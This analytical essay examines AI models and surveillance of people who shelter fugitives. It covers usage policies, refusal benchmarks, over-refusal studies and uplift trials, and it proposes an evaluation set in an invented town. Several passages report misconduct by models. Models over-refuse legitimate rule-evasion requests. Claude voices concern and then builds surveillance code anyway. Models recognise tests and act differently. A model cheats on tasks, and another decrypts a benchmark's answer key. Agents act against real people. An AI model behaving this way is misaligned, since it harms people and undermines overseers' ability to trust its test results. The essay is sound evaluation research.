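Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform, but only after Claude had done much of the engineering, whereas a refusal would have come earlier. AI companies publish rules about how people may use their models, and they train the models to refuse requests that break those rules. The training is imperfect, so a model may help with something its developer prohibits or refuse something harmless.

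### What the written rules cover

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. Customers may not use Claude to track a person's location or communications without consent. OpenAI's October 2025 policy similarly limits monitoring or profiling people through their private information. It also forbids customers to predict that somebody will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personal traits. This rule resembles the EU AI Act's ban and has the same gap, since a customer could argue that a phone call to a fugitive is evidence beyond profiling or personal traits.

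Google's December 2024 policy prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google can make exceptions, for instance when it thinks the public benefit outweighs the harm.

*Open-weight* developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Some also set rules for how people use it. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits collecting or inferring private information about people, unless the user has a legal right to do so. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3.2 model under the MIT licence, which does not limit what people do with the model.

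None of these rules mentions a target's relatives, friends or helpers. They still cover helpers in principle, because they protect anyone who has not agreed to be tracked. But consent is hard to apply to a network, because one person's records describe many others. The 465 people whose phones were analysed by a language model had all agreed to it, but the friends and relatives in their contact lists had not.

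Meta's exception is worse for helpers because it depends on the law. In a country where sheltering a fugitive is a crime, the police probably have a legal right to collect information about anyone they suspect of it. The rule would then restrict a private stalker but not the government hunting the fugitive.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy made an exception allowing police to analyse data to find missing people, provided they respected civil liberties. Such a search could expose a friend who took in a woman fleeing her husband.

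### The dispute over domestic surveillance

In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can stop military contractors from using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

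The department said that it had no wish to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* quotes Hegseth accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

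Hegseth is right that elected governments, not companies, should normally decide how to use the military. But a company that declines to sell a service on certain terms has little veto power if the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei's point about the law is also strong, and it matters a great deal to helpers. ICE has concluded that it may buy location data without a warrant. If ICE is right, "any lawful purpose" could include searching that data for a house where someone is hiding.

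The department did turn to another supplier, OpenAI. Hussain and Vincent describe an agreement in which OpenAI supplies models for classified work but prohibits mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting. To enforce these limits, OpenAI relies on contract terms and on running the models only in the cloud. In March, it announced further wording that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. As written, this closes the gap that Amodei described, but outsiders can't check how the department applies it to classified work.

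Both companies' limits apply to surveillance inside the United States, so they don't protect a family hiding abroad. A contract with the Defense Department also doesn't bind ICE, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so a company's general policy matters more for ICE. Semafor reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's policy limited how ICE, the FBI and the Secret Service could use Claude, and that the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement.

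### What happens when somebody asks directly

Hall's March 2026 test measured whether five AI models resist requests to help someone seize or abuse power. It used 138 scenarios based on what authoritarian governments have done, including some about companies abusing their users. Examples included building mass surveillance systems and using customers' data to find a company's critics. The test had six levels of difficulty, from plain requests to requests hidden in ordinary-looking work. Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as resistance.

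Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every plain request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. When the request unfolded over several messages, DeepSeek complied every time, but Claude and GPT-5.4 still never did. Hall had not yet checked the scores against human judgments.

The results for GPT-5.4 seem to conflict with those of Hussain and Vincent, who got substantive guidance from ChatGPT on 33 of 55 direct requests. The choice of requests probably explains part of the difference. Hall's were openly authoritarian, while some of Hussain and Vincent's, such as a request to design a large camera network, could have come from an ordinary engineer. Hussain and Vincent also used ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI does not disclose which model logged-out visitors were given.

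ChatGPT helped with six of seven direct requests about surveillance equipment but only two of seven about systems that would monitor people with little human involvement. In one of the monitoring cases, it described a system that would check posts by journalists and activists against a database of their known associates. This is the closest any of these tests comes to second-order targeting.

Hussain and Vincent chose their requests to show the range of possible answers, not to represent what people ask, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure ChatGPT's overall failure rate. A single person also did the main scoring. Still, their results show that the free version of ChatGPT often treated surveillance as a routine technical problem.

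SocialHarmBench, by Pandey, Son and colleagues, is broader. Its 585 requests cover 34 countries and seven areas, one of which is surveillance. It leaves out requests that might be innocent, which makes the answers easier to score but also removes the cases in which a model has the most trouble telling a persecutor from an ordinary user.

SocialHarmBench relies on automatic scoring, which can miss some of the harm. When Hussain and Vincent ran its two scoring programs on their own results, one rated 57 percent of the answers to direct requests as harmful, close to the 60 percent they had found themselves. But neither program gave a high score to any of four answers that Hussain and Vincent considered harmful, which combined a refusal with code for a narrower version of the task. Counting only refusals would have classified these answers as safe.

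In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared political requests with other harmful ones. They adapted 96 of Hall's requests, including some on surveillance, ethnic persecution and suppressing opposition, and matched 58 of them with equally severe requests about harms such as computer crime and harassment. The table gives the percentage that each model refused in English.

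| Model | Political abuse | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21 | 84 |
| Doubao | 97 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 79 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 88 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91 | 100 |

Every model refused requests for political abuse less often than requests for other harms, possibly because political abuse looks more like normal government work. A city office could ask for help keeping better records on protesters, for example, while a request to break into a computer sounds like a crime. The matching of requests by general harmfulness may also be imperfect, since that measure might not capture how dangerous a surveillance system is when misused.

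These results differ sharply from Hall's. DeepSeek complied with nearly 80 percent of Hall's plain requests but refused 79 percent of the requests in this study, while Gemini resisted most of Hall's but refused only a fifth here. The two studies used different versions of Gemini and probably of DeepSeek, and they worded and scored the requests differently. Whatever the cause, a single refusal rate is weak evidence of how a model will respond to another surveillance request.

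### When the request looks like ordinary work

At Hall's hardest level, the user asked for a small, harmless-sounding change to a computer program, but the surrounding code made the program's purpose obvious. All five models complied almost every time, including the two that had resisted every plain request. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a database that gave citizens social credit scores.

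Claude Opus 4.6 refused to improve a program for identifying and disrupting political dissidents, so at least one model could sometimes recognise a system's purpose. In another case, it raised a "significant concern" about the code and then made the change anyway, so part of the problem was that it didn't act on what it recognised. Hall's conclusion that models cannot yet evaluate the systems they help to build may therefore be too generous to them.

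The consultant on Mali's platform was using Claude to build software, not asking it how to spy on a country. Most of the steps in such a project look the same as steps in a legitimate one.

Harmful requests are harder to recognize when their purpose doesn't appear anywhere. A model asked only for a program that merges two contact lists and counts the names they share can't determine whether the program is for a wedding, a fraud investigation or a hunt for whoever is hiding a family.

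Refusing every suspicious-looking step would not work well either. Almost everyone who wants to merge contact lists has an innocent reason, so even a model that seldom made mistakes would refuse far more innocent people than people hunting for helpers. Each wrong refusal does far less harm than a police raid, but refusing the hunters may not prevent the raid, because they can write the program themselves.

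The purpose was obvious in Hall's test, so base rates don't excuse the failures there. A model that reads the rest of a program before changing it has much better evidence of the user's purpose than one that sees a single request. People also reveal their purpose over a long conversation, and Anthropic tests for this before releasing a model.

### Claude's surveillance tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, its report on testing the model before release, explains how these tests work. Anthropic's experts describe an imaginary user, including the user's goal and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards something harmful. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

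Anthropic substantially revised its tracking and surveillance conversations to keep up with new threats. In one of them, Sonnet 5 built a taxonomy for profiling people but declined to use it to classify social media posts. Anthropic's experts saw this as progress because the model distinguished more clearly between designing a framework and applying it to the real world.

The distinction between designing categories and sorting posts into them makes some sense, because a taxonomy can be useful for research and harms nobody until someone applies it to real people. But designing the categories may be the harder part of the job, and a user who has them can give the sorting to a clerk or a cheaper model. A helper whose post is labelled "sympathiser" would then be just as exposed as if Claude had done the sorting.

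Claude Mythos 5.1, a later and more capable Anthropic model, did worse than Mythos 5 on the surveillance conversations. Without a system prompt, it behaved appropriately in 73 percent of them, compared with 96 percent for Mythos 5.

A *system prompt* is the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it includes safety instructions, which Anthropic found improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But someone who builds a surveillance platform usually connects to the model directly and writes their own instructions, so the results without a system prompt are more relevant to that kind of user.

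The tests still don't measure how often such a user would succeed, because they left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies to its services, such as monitoring in real time and investigating accounts afterwards. Those safeguards can also catch a project whose individual requests all look innocent.

The same system card introduces a more realistic test of influence operations. Its 16 scenarios, with ten conversations each, include profiling dissidents and activists. The imaginary users reveal their intentions gradually, and many of their requests look like everyday tasks, such as debugging code, classifying posts or organising data. Partial help towards a harmful goal counts as a failure, so a model that built a taxonomy for profiling dissidents and then stopped would probably fail. Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately in 65 percent of these conversations, down from 79 percent for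 Mythos 5.

Mythos 5.1 also refused fewer harmless requests. Without a system prompt, it refused none of the single questions that were sensitive but appropriate to answer, while Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 percent. But it gave harmless responses to only 94.7 percent of harmful questions, compared with 96.7 percent for Sonnet 5. Answers about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap on harmful questions between Mythos 5.1 and other recent models, so that gap doesn't explain the drop on surveillance. Still, models that refuse fewer harmless requests often answer more harmful ones. One study of 32 models found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless requests.

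### When the user is an official

A police officer looking for a kidnapped child and one looking for a family in hiding may ask for the same analysis, and both may truthfully say they are police. A model cannot check their claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Mythos 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

Hall describes a disagreement over what models should do in such cases. One side wants models to have firm values so that they don't become tools for whoever is in power. The other regards AI as a normal technology whose use is up to the people who run it. A request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could be ordinary public administration, and on this view elected governments and courts should decide what is acceptable. Hall thinks both sides are partly right, and that models should be able to recognize what they are building while public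 institutions help determine what follows from that.

A model could sometimes avoid judging the government by looking for legal process instead. When the consultant in Bamako wanted the warrant check removed, Claude could have objected without deciding whether Mali's government was legitimate.

But legal process doesn't protect people from persecution that the law permits. In Germany in 1941, an official could have shown a model a valid legal basis for jailing anyone in contact with Jews. The model would have had to reject the law itself to refuse him, and few governments would want a foreign company's software to reject their laws. A developer therefore has to risk either helping persecutors or obstructing legitimate police work.

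A large government may also be able to negotiate different rules. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it could adjust its restrictions for selected government agencies, for example to allow legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Hall acknowledges that a test of the public version can't show what someone with special access could get a model to do.

### When a helper asks for advice

Suppose a woman is hiding a man from the secret police and asks a chatbot how to keep her phone from exposing him. She is asking for help breaking the law, and a kidnapper could ask exactly the same question. A model that refuses both would look safe in most of the tests above.

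*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond when people want to get around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. A language model wrote 1,290 short requests for help. In most of them, the rule was unjust, came from an illegitimate authority, was applied unfairly or had a justified exception. The rest were controls in which the rule was fair. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords, and one user was a journalist facing authoritarian censorship. The researchers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem immediately.

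Across 18 configurations, models declined 75.4 percent of the requests about bad rules and nearly 96 percent of those about fair rules, so they distinguished between the two, but not by much. Many requests needed information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get around a security system. When the researchers left those out, models still declined 59.6 percent.

Models discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5 percent of the cases about bad rules, though human reviewers thought the automatic scoring overstated this. More than half of the refusals included such a discussion, so a helper might get a sympathetic paragraph about unjust laws but no practical advice.

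Being more permissive doesn't solve this. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of the requests about bad rules, the highest share, but also with a third of those about fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 11 percent of the bad-rule requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished best between good and bad rules, but no model helped often with requests about bad rules and rarely with those about fair ones.

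The study counts a response as a refusal if it leaves the user unable to do what they asked, even if it suggests a lawyer or an official complaint. A lawyer may well be better than a trick for evading the rule when a tenant has an unreasonable landlord, but a complaint could be disastrous for a woman hiding someone in a country whose courts enforce the persecution. Models helped somewhat more often when the authority was illegitimate, but still only in 32.9 percent of cases.

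These figures are far higher than Anthropic's over-refusal rates of less than 1 percent, mainly because the requests differed. Anthropic measured refusals of requests it considered appropriate to answer, while Pattison and colleagues used requests that actually involve breaking rules. A helper's question could fall into either group, depending on how much she explains. A model will probably tell her how to turn off location sharing if that is all she asks, but it may decline if she adds that the police are looking for her guest.

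That would be bad because a model that knows about the guest could warn the helper of risks she hasn't thought of, such as her relatives' phones. She would also be worse off for explaining her situation honestly, whereas in Hall's test a harmless-sounding request got help for the person building the surveillance system. Nobody has tested this directly with people who are sheltering someone.

Refusal is also a poor measure when a person needs information more than a completed task. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) examined how AI systems respond to women facing coercive control, where one person dominates another's daily life. It measured whether a system refused to write a requested letter and whether its reply helped the woman recognise what was happening to her. In Catalan, French and Spanish, systems refused less often than in English but were better at recognising the control.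 Developers who ranked the languages by refusals alone would have tried to fix the replies that were already helping women most.

The language and place mentioned in a request can also matter in other ways. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests from imaginary citizens about lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organising a petition, strike or protest, and others for help writing about an opinion. A third of the requests were set in China, a third in foreign democracies and a third in invented towns, with otherwise identical wording.

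The four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of the otherwise identical ones set abroad. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The four American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising than on whether it criticised the government. The models refused 60 percent of requests to organise something and 33 percent of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. This is bad for helpers because sheltering a group of people requires coordination, as the Segals' chain of introductions did. The experiment didn't test requests to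 shelter anyone and can't show whether Chinese regulation caused the pattern, but the pattern fits what researchers have found about censorship in China.

In Chinese, the models often avoided helping without openly refusing. About 23 percent of their answers to political requests were heavily qualified or referred the user elsewhere, compared with 2 percent in English. A test that counted only open refusals would miss many of these answers. A frightened user might also fail to recognize the evasion and take a recommendation to contact the authorities as real advice.

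### Models that anyone can download

This assumes that the developer controls the model. When Anthropic bans an account, the user loses access to Claude. DeepSeek cannot cut off someone who has downloaded V3.2, and it may never learn who has a copy. Meta can write surveillance rules into a licence, but it has little hope of enforcing them against a foreign intelligence service.

Liu and colleagues distinguish between filters that a company runs on its own service and behavior trained into the model itself. A downloaded copy keeps the trained behavior but not the filters. The two small open-weight models they tested, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, refused 37 percent of the requests set in China and 22 percent of those set outside China, though the experiment could not establish whether training was the cause.

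Refusals offer limited protection because determined users can often get around them, and people who control a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. A refusal may therefore inconvenience a militia with seized phones and a capable computer, but it probably won't stop them. A lone harasser using an ordinary chatbot is easier to stop, since he depends on the company's service and may not know how to run another model.

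Downloadable models also have an advantage for helpers. A woman who asks a chatbot how to protect the man in her spare room may leave that question on a company's servers, under her account, where a court or a hacker might find it. If she runs a model on her own computer, the company never receives the question, though anyone who seizes the computer might still find it.

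## How should the added risk from AI be measured?

Most tests of AI models on surveillance report how often a model refuses. This rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure harm because it leaves out whether the answers were useful and whether the user could have managed without them. It also treats each request separately, so it misses harm that builds up over a series of harmless-looking answers.

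In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what several models could find out about 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. With web search switched on, neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek V3 refused any request, but 71 percent of the facts GPT-4o gave were correct, compared with 3 percent for DeepSeek. The two models would therefore look equally dangerous on a test that measured only refusals.

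The researchers also built an *agent*, a program in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Running on GPT-4o, the agent refused 30 percent of the time but found about 65 correct facts per person. If that average excludes refusals, the figure across all attempts is about 45. GPT-4o with ordinary web search refused less often but found only about five, so the agent was much more dangerous.

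Human experts found 15 facts per person, all correct, in about 18 minutes. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, took 14 minutes and produced about 80 correct facts and 21 false ones. A false fact about someone's friends could send police to the wrong home, and neither a refusal rate nor a count of correct facts would show such errors.

The measured risk also depends on what a tester counts as a refusal. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting claims spread by Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. Claude Opus 5 wrote a post in 56 percent of cases, but it repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse in only 13 percent. In many of the other posts, it removed the harmful part.

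### What trials with people have found

Measuring uplift requires comparing at least two groups of people, one with the model and one without. The largest trials come from biology, where researchers worry that AI could help novices make dangerous viruses.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks.

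The models may still have helped a little. At 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the group with models had got that far. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so it might also have made success less likely.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. The 57 novices worked on biology questions and programming problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a trial with inexperienced users can underestimate what a more skilled user would achieve.

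These results are compatible, since answering a question on a screen is easier than keeping cells alive. Searching phone records for helpers is more like the computer tasks, until someone has to check in person who is being hidden. Both trials used models from 2025, so their numbers don't apply to the much stronger models available now.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the group without models admitted using them occasionally. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring what participants use. It also recommends keeping to one version of the model, which Zhang and colleagues could not do because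 Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their study.

Researchers disagree about how much statistical evidence these trials need. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a stricter threshold of p below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, before anyone announces a new effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should drop significance tests and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do.

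When few participants succeed, meeting a strict standard of proof takes a large trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5 to 10 percent, a trial needs about 435 people per group at the usual significance threshold and about 740 at the stricter one. Description is the better choice for a small pilot, but it can't establish how many innocent people a tool would accuse, which requires a count.

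### A test in an invented town

Nobody has published a trial of this kind on finding people who help a target. The design proposed below combines existing methods.

Researchers would invent a town of people, make some of them helpers, and generate the calls, memberships, addresses and messages these people would leave behind. *ProfileFoundry* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) already provides much of the groundwork, with records of 100,000 invented adults in 40,338 households, including jobs, past addresses and about 519,000 relationships. Those relationships are mostly between relatives in the same household and between colleagues, so the researchers would have to add friendships, phone calls and the help itself.

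Participants would receive the town's records and the name of one target, and would have to name that person's helpers. A random draw would put each participant in one of three groups:

- **Neither:** the records, a search box and a spreadsheet
- **Ordinary software:** the same, plus a standard network program that calculates scores such as common neighbours
- **Model:** everything the software group has, plus a language model

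The model group needs the software too, because otherwise the comparison would mix the model's effect with the software's. Recruiting both novices and trained analysts would also be useful, as would running the model without a human user, since unaided models often beat the novices in biology. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, which measures what a model can do. A developer could run the town test with the model's safeguards off and then on, and use the difference to estimate how much protection they provide.

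The researchers would count correct identifications and false accusations, and record the hours and money spent. Because they already know who the helpers are, they can check whether each answer is correct instead of judging how dangerous it sounds.

Some towns should have no helpers, or no trace of them in the records, so that the right answer is to name nobody. In a pilot on a similar problem, Selvam and Ghosh showed three models an invented customer's file and an alert about a person with similar details. The models had to decide whether the alert was about the customer, was about someone else, or needed human review. With complete files, the three models were right at least 95 percent of the time. But in 160 cases where the file held too little evidence, Kimi K2.6 declared a match 38.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 7.5 percent and Grok 4.3 0.6 percent.

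Some models were also too cautious. In 40 cases where an incomplete file still held enough evidence, GPT-5.4 sent 80 percent to a human, Grok sent 37.5 percent, and Kimi sent none. A test with only complete files would have missed both problems.

The main weakness of an invented town is that participants can find only the patterns its designers put in. If the designers assume that hosts phone their guests, tools that look for phone calls will score well, even though real hosts may stop calling once the guest has moved in. Using several towns with different patterns would help. Even then, researchers could use the test only to compare tools, not to predict how many real helpers any of them would find.

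### How different measures rank the same result

Suppose the town has 10,000 people, including 20 helpers, and participants' time costs $25 an hour. The table gives invented averages per participant. The model group's cost includes $50 for the model.

| | Neither | Software | Software and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers found | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Innocent people accused | 10 | 24 | 184 |
| Hours | 40 | 20 | 10 |
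| Cost | $1,000 | $500 | $300 |
| Recall | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Precision | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| People classified correctly | 99.75% | 99.64% | 98.12% |
| Cost per helper found | $200 | $62.50 | $18.75 |

The model group is far ahead on recall, speed and cost, but last on precision and accuracy (the share of people classified correctly). Accuracy is almost useless here, since a group that named nobody would be 99.8 percent accurate.

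*F1* is a common way to combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × helpers found / (2 × helpers found + innocent people accused + helpers missed)

It also puts the model group last. A developer who reported only F1 might conclude that the model adds no risk, since people did better without it. But F1 measures how good a tool is, and counts false accusations against it. A measure of harm should add them instead:

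harm = a × helpers found + b × innocent people accused

Here *a* is the harm of exposing a helper and *b* is the harm of accusing an innocent person. The model group exposes the most helpers and accuses the most innocent people, so it does the most harm for any positive *a* and *b*.

With a more precise model, the comparison would depend on how the two harms are weighted. Suppose participants with the model found the same 16 helpers but accused only four innocent people. They would do more harm than the software group if 16a + 4b is greater than 8a + 24b, which is true when exposing a helper is more than 2.5 times as bad as accusing an innocent person. It could well be, since the police may also catch whoever the helper is hiding. But people will disagree about the ratio, which is a good reason to publish both counts.

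The measured risk also depends on the comparison group. The model group found 11 more helpers than people who had neither the model nor existing software. Existing software accounts for three of those, so the model added eight.

None of these results depends on the refusal rate. If the model had refused 60 percent of the participants' requests, they could have used the answers to the other 40 percent to identify 16 helpers, or none.

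### Requests that differ only in purpose

A developer could eliminate the model's contribution to the risk by making it refuse every question about people's connections, but this would also block legitimate requests. Testers should therefore include matched requests, which use the same records and ask for the same analysis but give different reasons. For example, one user might be looking for whoever took in a fugitive, another might be looking for a brother who went missing after a stroke, and a third might run a women's shelter and want to know whose contacts could reveal its address.

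Suppose model A refuses 90 of 100 hunting requests and 80 of 100 matching legitimate ones, while model B refuses 85 of the hunting requests and 10 of the legitimate ones. B is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, because its refusal rates differ by 75 percentage points and A's differ by only 10. A would still score higher on a test with only harmful requests.

Quelle and colleagues ran this kind of control by also asking for posts about harmless political claims. They found that many of the models that looked safest did so partly because they avoided political posts altogether. All but one of the Chinese-developed models were also 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write posts about factual claims critical of China than about matched harmless claims.

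Matched requests measure how a model responds to the reason it is given, which may be a lie. A violent husband, for example, can say he is looking for a missing relative. For such requests, the best answer may be to explain how to reach a tracing service that will pass on a message without revealing where the person is. Graders need a category for this answer, separate from listing names and refusing, much as the models in the pilot could send a case to a human.

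Unlike the helper counts, these answers need graders, and automated graders make mistakes. The automated grader that Quelle and colleagues used agreed with human reviewers 92.3 percent of the time on whether a model had complied, but only 84.6 percent of the time on exactly how harmful the answer was. At 92.3 percent agreement, the grader and human reviewers would disagree on about 154 of 2,000 answers, enough to hide a small difference between two models. People should check a sample from every category, particularly answers that combine a refusal with real help, as some did in Hussain and Vincent's study.

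### When the purpose appears late

An agent may do a lot of work before it sees any sign of what the work is for. In a longer version of the test, an agent would get a series of office chores, such as merging contact lists, correcting addresses and ranking people by how many contacts they share. At step 20 it would open a note and learn that the client wants to arrest whoever is housing a certain family. In a matched version, the note would be about delivering food parcels, and another version would have no note.

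An agent that refuses at step 21 may already have finished the ranked list, so the score should depend on what the user has by then. Testers could give the agent's unfinished work to a new participant and count how many helpers that person can find with it. They could do the same with answers from several separate conversations to see whether answers that are harmless separately help the participant find helpers when combined.

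The closest existing tests are privacy benchmarks for agents. Most rely on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient expects a physician to see but not a bank's loan officer. By the same reasoning, it is appropriate to give a host's address to the doctor who treats her guest, but not to the people hunting him.

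Benchmarks differ in how well they account for the setting in which information is shared. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the 2025 benchmark AgentDAM puts sensitive data in an agent's instructions and counts any use of it as a leak, whoever receives it. That rule would penalise an agent for giving a doctor the address of the right house. *AgentCIScope* (2026) takes the setting into account. In its opening example, someone in human resources asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a candidate update using emails and documents, and the agent discloses information it should have withheld.

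Other benchmarks cover groups of agents. AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios and 4,979 recorded runs. *Got a Secret?* (2026) simulates a social network of 2,533 agents, each with an invented human owner who has a name, an address and other private details.

These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent working for an ordinary user reveals too much. They can help protect a helper whose own assistant might mention her guest to a delivery company, but they don't test what an agent does when its user is trying to hunt her down.

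### Models that recognise a test

A town full of invented people may look like a test, and a model might behave differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than that developer's older ones. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

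Some models behave better when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of attempts instead of 34 percent. The line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

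However, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and right and wrong explanations had opposite effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and also describes mixed results, with a clear rise in refusals for one model and little effect in others.

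A model given the invented town could take it for a test of analytical skill and try hard to find every helper, or take it for a safety test and refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes these two beliefs and warns that an overall figure for test awareness can change while the part relevant to safety stays the same. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested affected a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

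Testers could measure the effect by running each task with no label, with a label calling it a test of skill, and with a label calling it a test of safety. If the results are close, the unlabelled figure is probably usable. If they are far apart, the testers should publish all three or decline to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

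Making the town more realistic would also help, but it conflicts with safety. Selvam and Ghosh gave their invented people email addresses ending in "profilefoundry.example" so that no message could reach a real person. A model can easily infer from such an address that the person is invented.

### Keeping the test from doing harm

An agent looking for an invented woman might find a real one with the same name. When Selvam and Ghosh compared their 100,000 people with the public database Wikidata, they got 342 possible matches with real people, and they couldn't check for resemblance to anyone who isn't well known. The test should therefore run on computers with no internet connection.

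This precaution is reasonable. In a cybersecurity test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI has since tightened internet controls, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them.

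Testers should also keep the answer key, the list of helpers, on a machine that the model cannot reach, even if the list is encrypted. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

Researchers could safely publish the design, the number of participants, and each group's counts of helpers found and innocent people accused, with margins of error. They should withhold the invented town's records with the helpers labelled, because a persecuting government usually lacks labelled examples and might find a large invented set a useful substitute for real ones. They should also withhold the most successful participants' conversations, which could serve as instructions for finding helpers.

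Keeping data and code secret makes mistakes harder to find. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research that found significant coding errors in roughly a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. Outside evaluators could rerun the analysis on the researchers' computers, and anyone could check the method on a small practice town with an unrealistic pattern of help. A public ranking of named models by how many helpers they find would also help persecutors choose one, so the developers should get those results first, with time to improve their safeguards before anyone else sees the ranking.

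## Can data stay useful without exposing the people around a target?

A model's refusal doesn't protect people from an analyst who uses a spreadsheet or a model that doesn't refuse. Other protections limit what anyone can learn from the data. All of them have drawbacks, because most records exist for a reason. For example, a phone company needs call records to send bills.

### Collecting less, deleting sooner and keeping records apart

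The simplest protection is never to make a record. If a church keeps no list of its visitors, nobody can steal the list, and a worse government can't inherit it. But a cautious person can't stop others from sharing data about them. Horvát and colleagues showed that a platform can use the address books its members upload to guess which non-members know each other. A non-member can't prevent this, but the platform could stop collecting the address books.

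Deleting records early limits how far back a search can go. If a phone company keeps records for three months, and a man last called his future host four months ago, the company can't reveal the call. This works only if the company deletes every copy. The resistance group that set fire to the Amsterdam population register in 1943 could not have destroyed every record of the people in it, because a building in The Hague held the receipts for their identity cards. Today the copies may include backups, data already sold to brokers, and models trained on the records.

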